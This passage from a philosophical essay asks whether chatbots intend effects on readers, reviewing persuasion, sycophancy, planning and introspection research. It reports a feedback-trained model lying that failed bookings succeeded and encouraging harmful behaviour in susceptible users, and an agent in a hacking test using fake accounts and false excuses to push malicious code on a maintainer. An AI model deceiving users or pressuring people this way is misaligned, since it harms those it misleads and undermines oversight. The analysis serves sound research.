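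$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{U} U\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\left[\sum_{U} U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\right].$$

The left side is the total utility the agent expects from its own policy. The right side is the total utility it would expect from the alternative if, in the circumstances $W$, the outcomes $Y$ were the same as they would have been under $\pi$. Neither $Y$ nor $W$ may include anything unnecessary. For the well letter, this means that a writer did not intentionally cause the bookings of households that had already decided to book, but may have intentionally caused the others.

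The result also depends on choices the tester must make, such as which alternatives to consider. Suppose the alternative to the urgent letter is to send nothing, which has a value of zero. Fixing the share persuaded would raise that value only to 5, which is not enough. We would have to fix the quality as well, and the test would count both as intended.

What a system intended also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Suppose the urgent letter gets people to book by frightening them, and the fright also makes them lose sleep. If we treat the fright and the lost sleep as separate outcomes, the system intended the fright, as a means to the bookings, but not the lost sleep. If we treat them as one outcome, it intended both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention is "very much model dependent" in this way. We have a fair idea of which options people considered and which outcomes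 they told apart, but we often don't know this about a language model.

### Trying the test on a chatbot

Nobody can directly observe a chatbot's utility function, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the test. An experimenter changes the situation so that an outcome is guaranteed and sees whether the system then behaves differently. They prove that this test agrees with the original definition if the system would act optimally under every such change and would depart from its usual policy only for a strict gain. Real chatbots meet these conditions approximately at best.

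Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4 for intentions in single exchanges. A user who feared he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call the emergency number and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 advised him to chew an aspirin. They take this change in advice as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek medical help.

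In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana" once. When a user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It just agreed if the user had already suggested a banana, but went on hinting if the user had suggested an apple. The apple case is a useful control because it shows that naming any fruit was not enough to stop the hints.

Ward and colleagues also report a case in which the test seems to fail. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user named the explosive and said he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have identified what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have led it to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. In either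 case, the sentence that was supposed to guarantee an outcome also had another effect. We can usually only tell a chatbot that an outcome is certain, and the added text may change its reply for other reasons.

An experimenter applying the test to the well letter would need many letters, because sampling makes them differ even when the request is the same. Some requests could mention a new law that sends a technician to test every well in July, and others a law that sends somebody to inspect every roof. If urgent letters became rarer only when the law concerned wells, that would be some evidence that the chatbot had written urgently in order to get wells tested. The worry about imitation would remain, because sensible people do not plead for something that will happen anyway, and a model trained on their letters may have learned not to. This worry would trouble interpretationists less than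 representationalists, who would also want to look inside the model.

### How persuasive chatbots are

Far more research has examined whether chatbots persuade people than whether they aim to. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes on average with a model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a given side, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had no such conversation.

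Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. GPT-4o was also 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it had written, a text like the well letter.

In one part of their study, Hackenburg and colleagues selected text for its effect on readers. They trained a reward model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn a language model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With open-source models, this increased the change in opinion by 2.3 points. It also increased the number of factual claims and made them slightly less accurate, although nobody had instructed the models to be inaccurate.

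If we treat the predicted effect as this arrangement's utility, it passes Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test almost automatically, because any other reply would have been just as good if all replies were certain to change opinion equally. But passing in this way means little more than that the software sorts replies by a number. Ward and colleagues warn that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and that attributing intentions is more appropriate the more a system resembles a rational agent. Here one network wrote the candidate replies without seeing their scores, and another only scored them. The researchers clearly aimed to change opinions, but it is much less clear that either network did.

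Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later compared models with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The study used 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, each did about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models beat the ordinary workers by 8.2 points, the tournament's best by 5.6 and the debaters by 4.6.

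Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours, letting them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coached debaters still lost by 4.1 points. But they matched the models when the researchers made the models write messages of about 50 words and wait about a minute and a half before each reply, as the debaters did. Without these limits, the models averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

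In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people another £1 and could not detect an effect on donations from either the model or the canvassers. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

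The size of an effect on people's opinions is little evidence of an aim to change them. The study's human persuaders were asked and paid to persuade, and presumably tried, but the ordinary workers among them moved opinion by only 4.7 points. Limiting the models to short, slow messages reduced their effect by about 4 points, but it would be odd to conclude that a delay of 92 seconds made them try less hard. A large effect can come from sending many claims very quickly. To find out whether the models sent those claims in order to change opinions, we would need to know what they would have written to someone who was going to change her mind anyway.

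### Training on approval

Chatbots often agree with users too readily and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. Training on people's approval could produce sycophancy even if nothing in the system aims to please. If people reward replies that agree with them, training will strengthen whatever leads to agreement, just as the county's trial mailing would favour whatever leads to bookings.

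Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, but the user could not see the failure. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, and during training it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In conversations about politics, it learned to agree strongly with users, even when their views were extreme.

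In conversations modelled on therapy, some simulated users approved when the model encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug abuse or violence, and others did not. The model saw a short description of each user, which suggested that the susceptible ones were gullible or too dependent on it. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else proper advice. It also learned to identify them when the descriptions did not call them gullible. After this training, the model scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy.

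This is better evidence of an aim than an effect size is, because the model's replies varied with something that determined how the reader would react. But training could have produced a fixed habit of encouraging users with certain descriptions, which would have the function of getting approval and would look the same as an aim from outside. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue triggers. An experimenter could apply the counterfactual test by telling the model that a dependent user would give a thumbs-up whatever it wrote. If the model then gave her the same proper advice as everyone else, it had been encouraging her in order to get her approval. If it went on encouraging her, it was more probably following a habit.

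When Williams and colleagues used another model to filter the false booking confirmations out of the training data, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The new tactic came from further training, whereas a person who switched tactics this way in the middle of a conversation would seem determined to avoid a bad rating. When the researchers had the trained model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, and it sometimes showed a willingness to deceive users for their own good. Williams and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its reply, so they draw no firm conclusion about its intentions.

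All their users were simulated, and they describe some of the settings as unrealistic. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues, published at about the same time, in which training on the judgements of real people led models to convince them of wrong answers. Experiments published by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025 suggest that tailoring replies to the reader may not make them much more persuasive. Giving models a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some conditions details such as age and party, increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average. Political arguments that persuade one person may persuade most people, whereas the simulated users differed sharply in what they rewarded.

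If the chatbot aims to affect anyone, it is more likely to be the official than the residents, because the chatbot was trained on approval and the residents had no part in rating its letters. A letter can delight the official who ordered it even if all four hundred recipients throw it away immediately.

### An agent and a software maintainer

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that an agent had tried to influence real people. Alspach (2026) reports in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* that the agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project during a test of its hacking abilities. It created fake online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

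SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a student warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, then altered the code, claimed that the harmful part had been left in by accident, and kept urging the maintainer to accept the code. A second account, which the agent had also created, joined the discussion as a satisfied user who had checked the code independently, but the maintainer rejected it.

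Unlike the chatbot that learned to talk users out of booking, this agent changed tactics within a single task, in response to a reader's objection. The second account would have had no purpose if the maintainer had already approved the code. This is close to the evidence the counterfactual test requires, though nobody reran the episode with a more compliant maintainer. The agent openly urged him to accept the code, but the second account could work only if he did not realize what it was for. The account is therefore evidence of a perlocutionary intention at most.

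According to SC Media, the agent wrongly believed that infecting this project would give it control of a system it had to break into for the test. This mistake doesn't count against its having an intention, because both versions of the definition assess an action by what the agent believes. By either version, it intended to win the maintainer's approval as a step towards finishing the test.

The Institute urges caution. SC Media's *AI agents caught using social engineering in UK security tests* notes that the Institute acknowledged its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. It had given the agent full internet access and switched off safeguards that normally limit hacking. This is also a single incident, like GPT-4's excuse to the TaskRabbit worker, but the record is longer and shows the agent responding to what people wrote.

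### Aims that come from an instruction

Nearly all the systems described above were following someone's instructions. The official likewise asked the chatbot for a letter that would persuade residents. One could say that the official had the aim and the chatbot merely carried it out, as a printer does.

Acting on instructions doesn't rule out aiming at an effect in readers, since a clerk who writes to well owners on her manager's orders can still have that aim herself. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider someone who acts with a gun to his head. On their account, nobody intends the only thing they could have done, so whether he acted intentionally depends on whether we count refusing as one of his options. The chatbot could have written many different letters, unlike the official's printer, which could produce only the page it received.

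How much the instruction leaves open also matters. The official asked the chatbot to persuade residents but never mentioned the ten minutes. If the chatbot included them to make residents more likely to book, it had at least one aim that nobody had given it, even if that aim served the official's. The maintainer incident is a clearer case because the testers set the task but did not ask the agent to pressure anyone. The persuasion experiments are weaker evidence of such aims because the researchers usually prescribed the strategy as well as the goal.

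A sceptic can reply that a chatbot drops its aim as soon as the prompt changes. The same model would write an equally skilful letter against testing wells if asked. A barrister can also argue either side, and she still intends to convince the jury while she is arguing. But she took the case for reasons of her own, such as her fee or her reputation, whereas a chatbot may be driven only by a tendency to do as people ask. On Frankish's view, that tendency is the chatbot's only desire, and it would care about the bookings only as part of playing the game well.

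Experiments could partly settle this disagreement. Suppose an agent learns, while preparing the mailing, that a plain list of appointment times would get more wells tested than a persuasive letter, but that the official prefers the letter and will never see the booking figures. If the agent sends the letter without mentioning the list, it was probably seeking the official's approval or just following the request. If it sends the list, or at least argues for it, we would have some reason to think it had adopted the official's aim.

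## Whether the message is settled before the words

Even a chatbot that had adopted the official's aim would need something to tell the residents. When a clerk writes "Arsenic has no colour, smell or taste", we assume she had the point in mind before she finished the sentence and chose her words to convey it. If she had written "Arsenic has no" and then waited to see which word came next, we would doubt she was trying to tell anyone anything. A language model seems to write this way, since it produces one token and then calculates the next.

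We shouldn't demand more planning of language models than people manage. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological studies according to which people plan ahead when they speak, even though their general capacity for planning is limited. Most of us have started a sentence without knowing exactly how it would end. The clerk doesn't need to have the wording ready either. She only needs to have settled on a message firmly enough for it to affect her choice of words.

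### How a model could plan while writing one token at a time

A language model outputs one token at a time, but we can't tell from this how much of the message it has already worked out. A typist also presses one key at a time, and she may know what the whole letter will say. When the network processes the end of the official's request, it computes far more than it needs to choose the word "Dear". Later steps can use the rest, so a state that forms before the letter begins could influence its second paragraph.

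Training a model to predict the next token may even encourage it to plan ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word will probably be "a" or "an", and a model can better predict which one if it has already arrived at "accountant".

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a system that spends the same time on every token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning" on its own. Maar and colleagues reply that a model could still plan with simpler rules of thumb, which is enough to write a rhyming line. Writing a sentence about arsenic probably doesn't require much more planning than that.

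### Rhymes chosen before the line

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024, the first line of a couplet: "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The last word had to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after the rest of the line. A model that chose its rhyme only at the end of the line might reach a point where no rhyme made sense.

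To find out when "rabbit" entered the calculation, Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the first using 30 million "features", units that often respond to a single recognisable concept. They then traced which features contributed to the last word. An important group of them was active at the line break, before the second line had begun, although the researchers had expected to find improvisation. The end of "grab it" had activated features for its rhyme, and these had activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit".

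This trace describes an imitation of the model, so the researchers tested it by changing the real model's internal state. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model ended on "habit" much more often and also changed the words leading up to it, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" taken from another poem, the model became more likely to end on "green", although it doesn't rhyme. The same change had no effect at tokens other than the line break.

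In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line 70 per cent of the time with the word the researchers had added, "rabbit" or "green". A line that had originally ended with "the peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Another ended with "a timid hare" after the researchers added "rabbit", which suggests that the feature represents the idea of the animal as well as the word.

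Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. They say their tracing method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they selected their examples from those successes. The experiments show that this model sometimes plans a rhyme, but not how often models plan in general.

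Still, these results refute the claim that a language model can only improvise, though they don't show that the model had a message. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, so the model may not yet have made anything like the commitment that Bratman's theory requires. People who write verse also sometimes choose a rhyme first and then look for something to say with it.

### Tests on other models

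Maar and colleagues object that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a single closed model, which outsiders cannot reproduce. They tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, using a simpler method. To turn a rhyme in "-ing" into one in "-ight", they recorded a model's internal state at the end of 85 first lines of each kind and took the difference between the averages:

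$$s = 1.5 \times \left(\bar{x}_{\text{-ight}} - \bar{x}_{\text{-ing}}\right)$$

They then added $s$ to the model's state at a single token near the end of a new first line. For example, one model had followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the change, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The models generally produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed without the change.

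Maar and colleagues also tested whether the middle of a line leads up to its rhyme. They took second lines that a model had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the model supply a new final word. If the model had chosen "bathed in a golden" to lead up to an "-ight" rhyme, it should end the line with an "-ight" word more often than chance, even without the first line. All the models did so.

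Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define planning more strictly. After $n$ tokens of text, a model is planning only if an internal state causes it both to produce a particular word or concept at position $n+k$, where $k > 1$, and to write words before it that make it fit. Predicting the later word from the model's internal state isn't enough. We could predict the next numbers from a program that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but the program isn't planning them. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes places in the network where researchers can read off the coming rhyme from places where changing the state redirects it.

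Hanna and Ameisen tested five models from the Qwen-3 family on sentences such as the one about financial records. The smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest, with 14 billion parameters, usually wrote "an" where it was needed. When the researchers switched off the features for words such as "accountant", models that had correctly written "an" did so less reliably. When they multiplied these features by five where a model had failed, it did much better. The model probably isn't just storing "an accountant" as a single phrase, because it also planned in sentences like "Now there is 1", where the number of dogs left determines whether to write "is" or "are", and it is unlikely to have stored that as a phrase.

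Hanna and Ameisen obtained weaker results with couplets. The models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones did little to prepare for it in the intervening words. Maar and colleagues, who also tested Qwen-3 models, did find preparation. The results may differ partly because Maar and colleagues counted any drift towards a family of rhymes, while Hanna and Ameisen looked for the effect of a particular planned word. Both groups tested models much smaller than today's leading ones. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size, so larger models may well plan further ahead.

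### From a word to a claim

Planning a rhyme is weak evidence of planning a message, but Maar and colleagues ran a similar experiment with questions. When they changed a model's state at the question mark, it could answer with a different noun, and the article before the noun tended to change as well. The model had already settled part of what it was going to say.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) studied whole replies to eight open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". They collected 50 replies to each request from a chat model and from the base model behind it. For every request, the chat model chose from fewer topics than the base model and repeated its most common one more often. When the researchers started the chat model's reply with a different topic, such as "Haggis is", it predicted each following token with less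 certainty than when somebody had asked about haggis.

They conclude that the chat model commits to a topic before its first token. That may be right, but a preference for one topic doesn't establish it, just as predictable counting doesn't establish planning. A model that chose its topic only on reaching the relevant word, and nearly always chose pizza, would produce the same replies. The chat model's uncertainty after "Haggis is" could reflect a broken plan or just an unusual opening.

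Planning a claim takes more than settling on a topic. Someone can decide to write about arsenic without having decided to say that it has no taste, and an internal state that represents only arsenic can't be true or false. To show that the chatbot had planned the claim, researchers would need to find a state, present before the sentence begins, that encodes whether arsenic can be tasted. They could then reverse that state and sample many letters. If the letters told residents, in varied wording, that they would notice the taste, the claim would have been settled before the words. If the only change were that the word "no" disappeared, the researchers would have found a plan for a word.

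### Asking a model whether it meant what it said

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether a model can use an earlier plan to tell what it meant to say. Some chatbots let another party write part of their reply, called a prefill. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and prefilled the answer with a random word, such as "bread". He then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically said it was an accident.

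Lindsey next took the model's typical state when it was about to talk about bread, which he had recorded earlier, and added it while the model was processing the sentence, before the word "bread" appeared. When this worked, the model now said that it had meant the word, and made up a reason for having thought of bread.

He repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentences and words. As a control, he added the state for some other word, to check that the model wasn't just reacting to any interference. Adding the state for "bread" only after the reply had no similar effect. So when the model said whether it had meant the word, it seems to have used something from before the word appeared, rather than just rereading the conversation and working out what it would have said.

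The effect was significant only within a limited range of the network's layers. It was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, and weaker in many of the others. In a separate experiment, he told models that he might plant a "thought" in them and asked whether they noticed one. Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the planted concept about 20 per cent of the time, with no false alarms in 100 trials where nothing was planted. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) broadly replicates this result in Qwen and Llama models, but reports that these models often notice the interference and name the wrong concept.

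Lindsey suggests that part of the network may check how likely a word was given the model's earlier states. He calls what this check relies on the model's prior "intentions", but a prediction would serve equally well. A man who knows that he always says "um" before giving his age can predict his next word without intending to say it. Lindsey speaks of intentions because the chatbot's reply is drawn from the model's predictions. This gives them a role that the man's prediction lacks, but it doesn't by itself make them an intention to tell anyone anything.

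Another problem is that Lindsey planted the state while the model was processing the sentence, which may have made the sentence seem related to bread. "Bread" would then be a sensible answer, and the model could accept it without having planned to say it. He checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, but a model could copy it perfectly and still associate it with bread.

Training could explain some of the denials too. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) asked ten open models the same question about replies that others had started for them (*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*). The models said they had intended 25.3 per cent of these replies, and their denials came mainly from what they had learned about refusing requests. A model may therefore deny intending a reply because it is the kind of thing a chatbot shouldn't say, without comparing the reply with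 any plan.

Asvin G. and Lindsey tried a related experiment on Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The model answered an open-ended request, and was then asked whether someone else had started its answer (a prefill). Before it reported, the researchers replaced the internal states it had stored while reading "Think of a food" with those from "Describe haggis". The model could then wrongly report a prefill when it had written the whole answer itself. This worked for all eight topics, although not with every timing. They also tested the reverse on five topics where the model had correctly detected a prefill. After the replacement, the probability that it would report one fell below 1 per cent for four topics and to 16 per cent for the fifth.

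They take the stored states to contain the model's intention. But "Describe haggis" names the food, so the replacement also changed the model's record of what the user had asked. If the recorded request is about haggis and the answer is about pizza, the model can detect the mismatch without remembering any plan. Replacing one topic the model had chosen freely with another would give better evidence, because the user's request would stay the same.

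The model's invented reason for saying "bread" has a close human parallel. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues had people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Many didn't notice, and explained why they had chosen the face they had rejected. Their explanations could not have been right, but they had still made a real choice. So a chatbot that invents an explanation may still have had a plan, though its saying "I meant that" doesn't show that it did.

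### Aims written down before the letter

A reasoning trace might seem to show that the message is settled before the words. Suppose the chatbot writes, before starting the letter, "Residents may assume they would taste arsenic, so begin with that. Mention the ten minutes to make the test seem easy." This trace contains both the message and its intended effect on the reader.

Researchers call such text faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the result. Models' explanations are often unfaithful. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. Inside the network, one pathway estimated the sum while another determined that it ended in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had learned to explain addition using a different method from the one it used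 to calculate.

To measure faithfulness, researchers often add a hint to a question, such as a remark that suggests a particular answer, and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint when the model follows it. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models revealed their use of hints in only 1 to 20 per cent of cases. In Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), faithfulness ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across 12 open models, and a model's training method predicted its score better than its size did. These figures show that a trace can easily leave out something that affected the answer. The chatbot's trace might mention residents, for example, when the letter was shaped more by what usually pleases officials. Because the figures come from different models and tests, they don't show that faithfulness improved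 between the two years.

But unfaithful reasoning can also be evidence of planning. Maar and colleagues point out that a model can justify a suggested answer before stating it only if it already represents that answer while writing the justification. Its reasoning then leads up to a conclusion it reached earlier, just as the words of a couplet can lead up to "rabbit". The answer to a question is often a claim, so this is some evidence that a model can settle on a claim before putting it into words. The evidence is indirect, though, and usually comes from tasks where the possible answers are few and known in advance.

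A trace written before a letter also differs from an explanation given afterwards, because the network processes the trace when it writes the letter. Even if the trace doesn't report an earlier decision, it can still work as a plan, just as a shopping list can guide someone who wrote it without much thought. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes research that tests this by corrupting individual reasoning steps and measuring the effect on the answer. In one such study, the steps stopped influencing the answer about 70 to 85 per cent of the way through the text, so much of the reasoning before that point could matter.

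Researchers could do the same with the letter by changing "to make the test seem easy" to "so that residents can plan their day", leaving the rest of the trace alone, and generating several hundred letters. The stated aim guided the wording if "only ten minutes" became "allow ten minutes, plus time to find the tap", but not if the letters stayed the same.

Such a result would be evidence that the chatbot planned an effect on readers, at least where the plan is written out. To find an unwritten plan, researchers would have to look inside the network, before it writes the sentence about the ten minutes, for a state that represents residents putting off the test. Suppressing that state should make the chatbot leave out the ten minutes, and changing it to a worry about cost should make the chatbot mention that the county pays. The planning experiments described here looked for rhymes, answers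 and topics, and a model could plan all of these without representing a reader.

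## Representing the reader and intending to be understood

A system can hardly want to be understood unless it represents someone who might understand it, although representing a reader doesn't guarantee that it wants this. The resident, for example, assumed she would taste anything bad in her water. A writer who takes that assumption into account has a reason to say that arsenic has no taste. Without a reader in mind, the writer would have no reason to choose that fact over arsenic's atomic number.

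### What internal states reveal about the user

Most research on how language models represent readers looks for a representation of the user, the person typing. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal states of an open chatbot. They displayed the estimates on a dashboard beside the conversation. Users could alter the estimates, which changed how the chatbot behaved.

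*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) applies similar probes to other models and tests for race as well. It also gives a reason to look inside the network as well as at the replies, because two of the models sometimes gave answers that showed they had retained the user's age without mentioning it.

Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a probe's accuracy may show only that the conversation itself reveals the answer. Garg, an independent researcher, trained a simple classifier on the words and short strings of letters in conversations released by Chen and colleagues, without using any language model's internal states.

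| Attribute | Chen and colleagues' probes | Wording alone | Always guessing the commonest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 25% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% | 50% |
| Education | 96% | 97% | 33% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% | 33% |

The wording revealed so much about the users because two language models had played them, writing to fit each attribute. When Garg trained the classifier on one model's conversations and tested it on the other's, its accuracy fell to between 76 and 90 per cent, so it had partly learned the first model's style.

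Garg measures what a probe adds by comparing its accuracy $P$ with a floor $F$, the accuracy that simple features of the input already allow, and a ceiling $C$, the best that anyone could do from the whole input:

$$U = \frac{P - F}{C - F}$$

For gender this gives $(0.94 - 0.92)/(1 - 0.92)$, or about a quarter. Garg puts little weight on this figure because the gap between floor and ceiling is so small that a difference of one or two points changes it a lot. The Othello model that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss does well by the same measure. For the floor there, Garg used a record of where players had placed their discs, ignoring the moves that flip a disc to the other colour. Probes that classified each square as "mine", "theirs" or empty recovered 92 per cent of the gap between that floor and perfect accuracy. So probes can find more than is evident from the input, but we can't tell from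 the user conversations whether they did. Garg adds that the chatbot may still have a model of its user.

The dashboard's effect on replies is separate evidence, since the wording of a conversation can't explain why changing an internal state changes the output. This effect shows that the network uses the state. But a state that separates older users from younger ones might represent writing style rather than age, and changing it would still change the replies of a chatbot that responds to style.

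A more basic problem with the well letter is that the user is the official, so these studies would show at most how the chatbot represents the official. The residents appear only in the official's request, much as characters appear in a story.

### Reading an intent without acting on it

Even a model that represents what someone wants may not write accordingly. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) studied messages in which people share something they have made. Half the senders want acknowledgment and say, for example, that they are proud of their work, while the other half want criticism. Both kinds of message end with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now."

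Kwon trained a probe on the model's state just before it replied, using seven wordings of each intent, and tested it on an eighth. In all six models, the probe told the two intents apart perfectly at its best layer, while a word-counting program did no better than chance. Garg recommends this kind of baseline. But a word counter treats "flaws" and "faults" as unrelated, so part of the probe's advantage may come from synonyms.

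In a harder version, nobody stated a preference, and the sender instead mentioned a detail such as the object being a birthday present for a parent or going into a portfolio. The probe was still right 87 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for a method based on word counts.

Three of the six models often failed to act on this information. When senders wanted acknowledgement, these models gave it without unrequested feedback in only 57 to 65 per cent of cases, while the other three did so in 82 to 93 per cent. Kwon raised the three weaker models' rates to between 85 and 98 per cent by adding a direction derived from the probe to their internal states. In two of them, this also removed most of the criticism that other senders had explicitly asked for. With a second pair of intents, wanting support or wanting help, random changes to the internal states worked about as well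 as adding the learned direction.

This is a single preprint by an independent researcher, and it concerns whether a model can recognize somebody's communicative intent, so it isn't evidence that a model has such an intent itself. It does show that finding a representation of the reader inside a chatbot wouldn't establish that the chatbot wrote for that reader. Researchers would still have to change the representation and see whether the letter changed too. Kwon cites work by Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) that used probes and steering on the beliefs of story characters, so something similar may be possible for people the model only reads about.

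Jacob Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that a model can infer what sort of agent probably wrote a text, and that its representation of that agent can shape what it writes next, as communicative intentions shape what people write. Kwon found that base models also represent the sender's intent, and takes this to support Andreas. If Andreas is right, the chatbot might represent a concerned county official who wants to inform residents, and write what such a person would write. But a novelist can represent a murderer's intentions in great detail without having them, so this would not be enough to show that the chatbot itself intended to inform anyone.

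### False-belief tests

To take account of the resident who trusts her sense of taste, a writer has to recognise that she believes something false. Developmental psychologists have tested children for this ability since the 1980s. In the best-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Children are then asked where Sally will look for it. Some say the box, because that is where the marble is, but the correct answer is the basket, because Sally believes it is still there.

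Language models do well on such stories. Michal Kosinski had a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write forty new stories, so that a model could not have memorised them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. In 2024, Winnie Street and colleagues tested nested mental states, such as "I know that you believe that I want". At six levels of nesting, GPT-4 was right 93 per cent of the time and adults 82 per cent. Grice's account needs fewer levels than that, but the questions were about characters in stories. A model may be able to say what one character wants another to believe without wanting its own reader to believe anything when it writes a letter.

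Tomer Ullman found in 2023 that small changes could undo this success. In one standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that anyone could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered as though the person would believe the label. It seems to have relied on the story's resemblance to familiar ones.

GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, but *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still describes the same combination of strong results on classic tasks and brittleness when the format changes. It also points out that most tests only count correct answers, although people make a characteristic mistake on these tasks. Adults who know where an object really is overestimate the chance that a character with a false belief about its location will look in the correct place. If a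 model made the same mistake, that would be some evidence that it solves the task as people do.

In *Doing Things with Words*, Lombardi and Lenci (2025) had a model choose actions instead of answering questions about beliefs. In one scenario, someone asks, "Can you open the window?" If the speaker doesn't know the handle is broken, this is a request, and a listener who does know should explain the problem. If both know about the handle, and each knows the other knows, the speaker is probably asking whether the window still opens. Across 200 simulations, the model often chose actions that didn't fit what the characters believed. Lombardi and Lenci suspect that earlier successes came from shallow statistical associations.

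The test used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so we can't learn much from it about current systems. Some of the scenarios also don't require any thought about the speaker. A listener who knows that the handle is broken can say so whatever the speaker believes. Comparing the case where only the listener knows with the one where both know is more informative, because there the right response depends on what the speaker had in mind.

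*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that large commercial models perform about as well as older children and adults. It also cites work by Trott and colleagues suggesting that the statistics of language could in principle be enough to make a model sensitive to characters' beliefs. That result explains only how a model might acquire the sensitivity, although it is often read as debunking. A model that had learned from text to notice when a reader is missing a fact, and used this in unfamiliar cases, would have what the writer of the well letter needs. The brittleness is a more serious problem because it suggests that some models haven't learned this.

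### Tiehen's argument from causation

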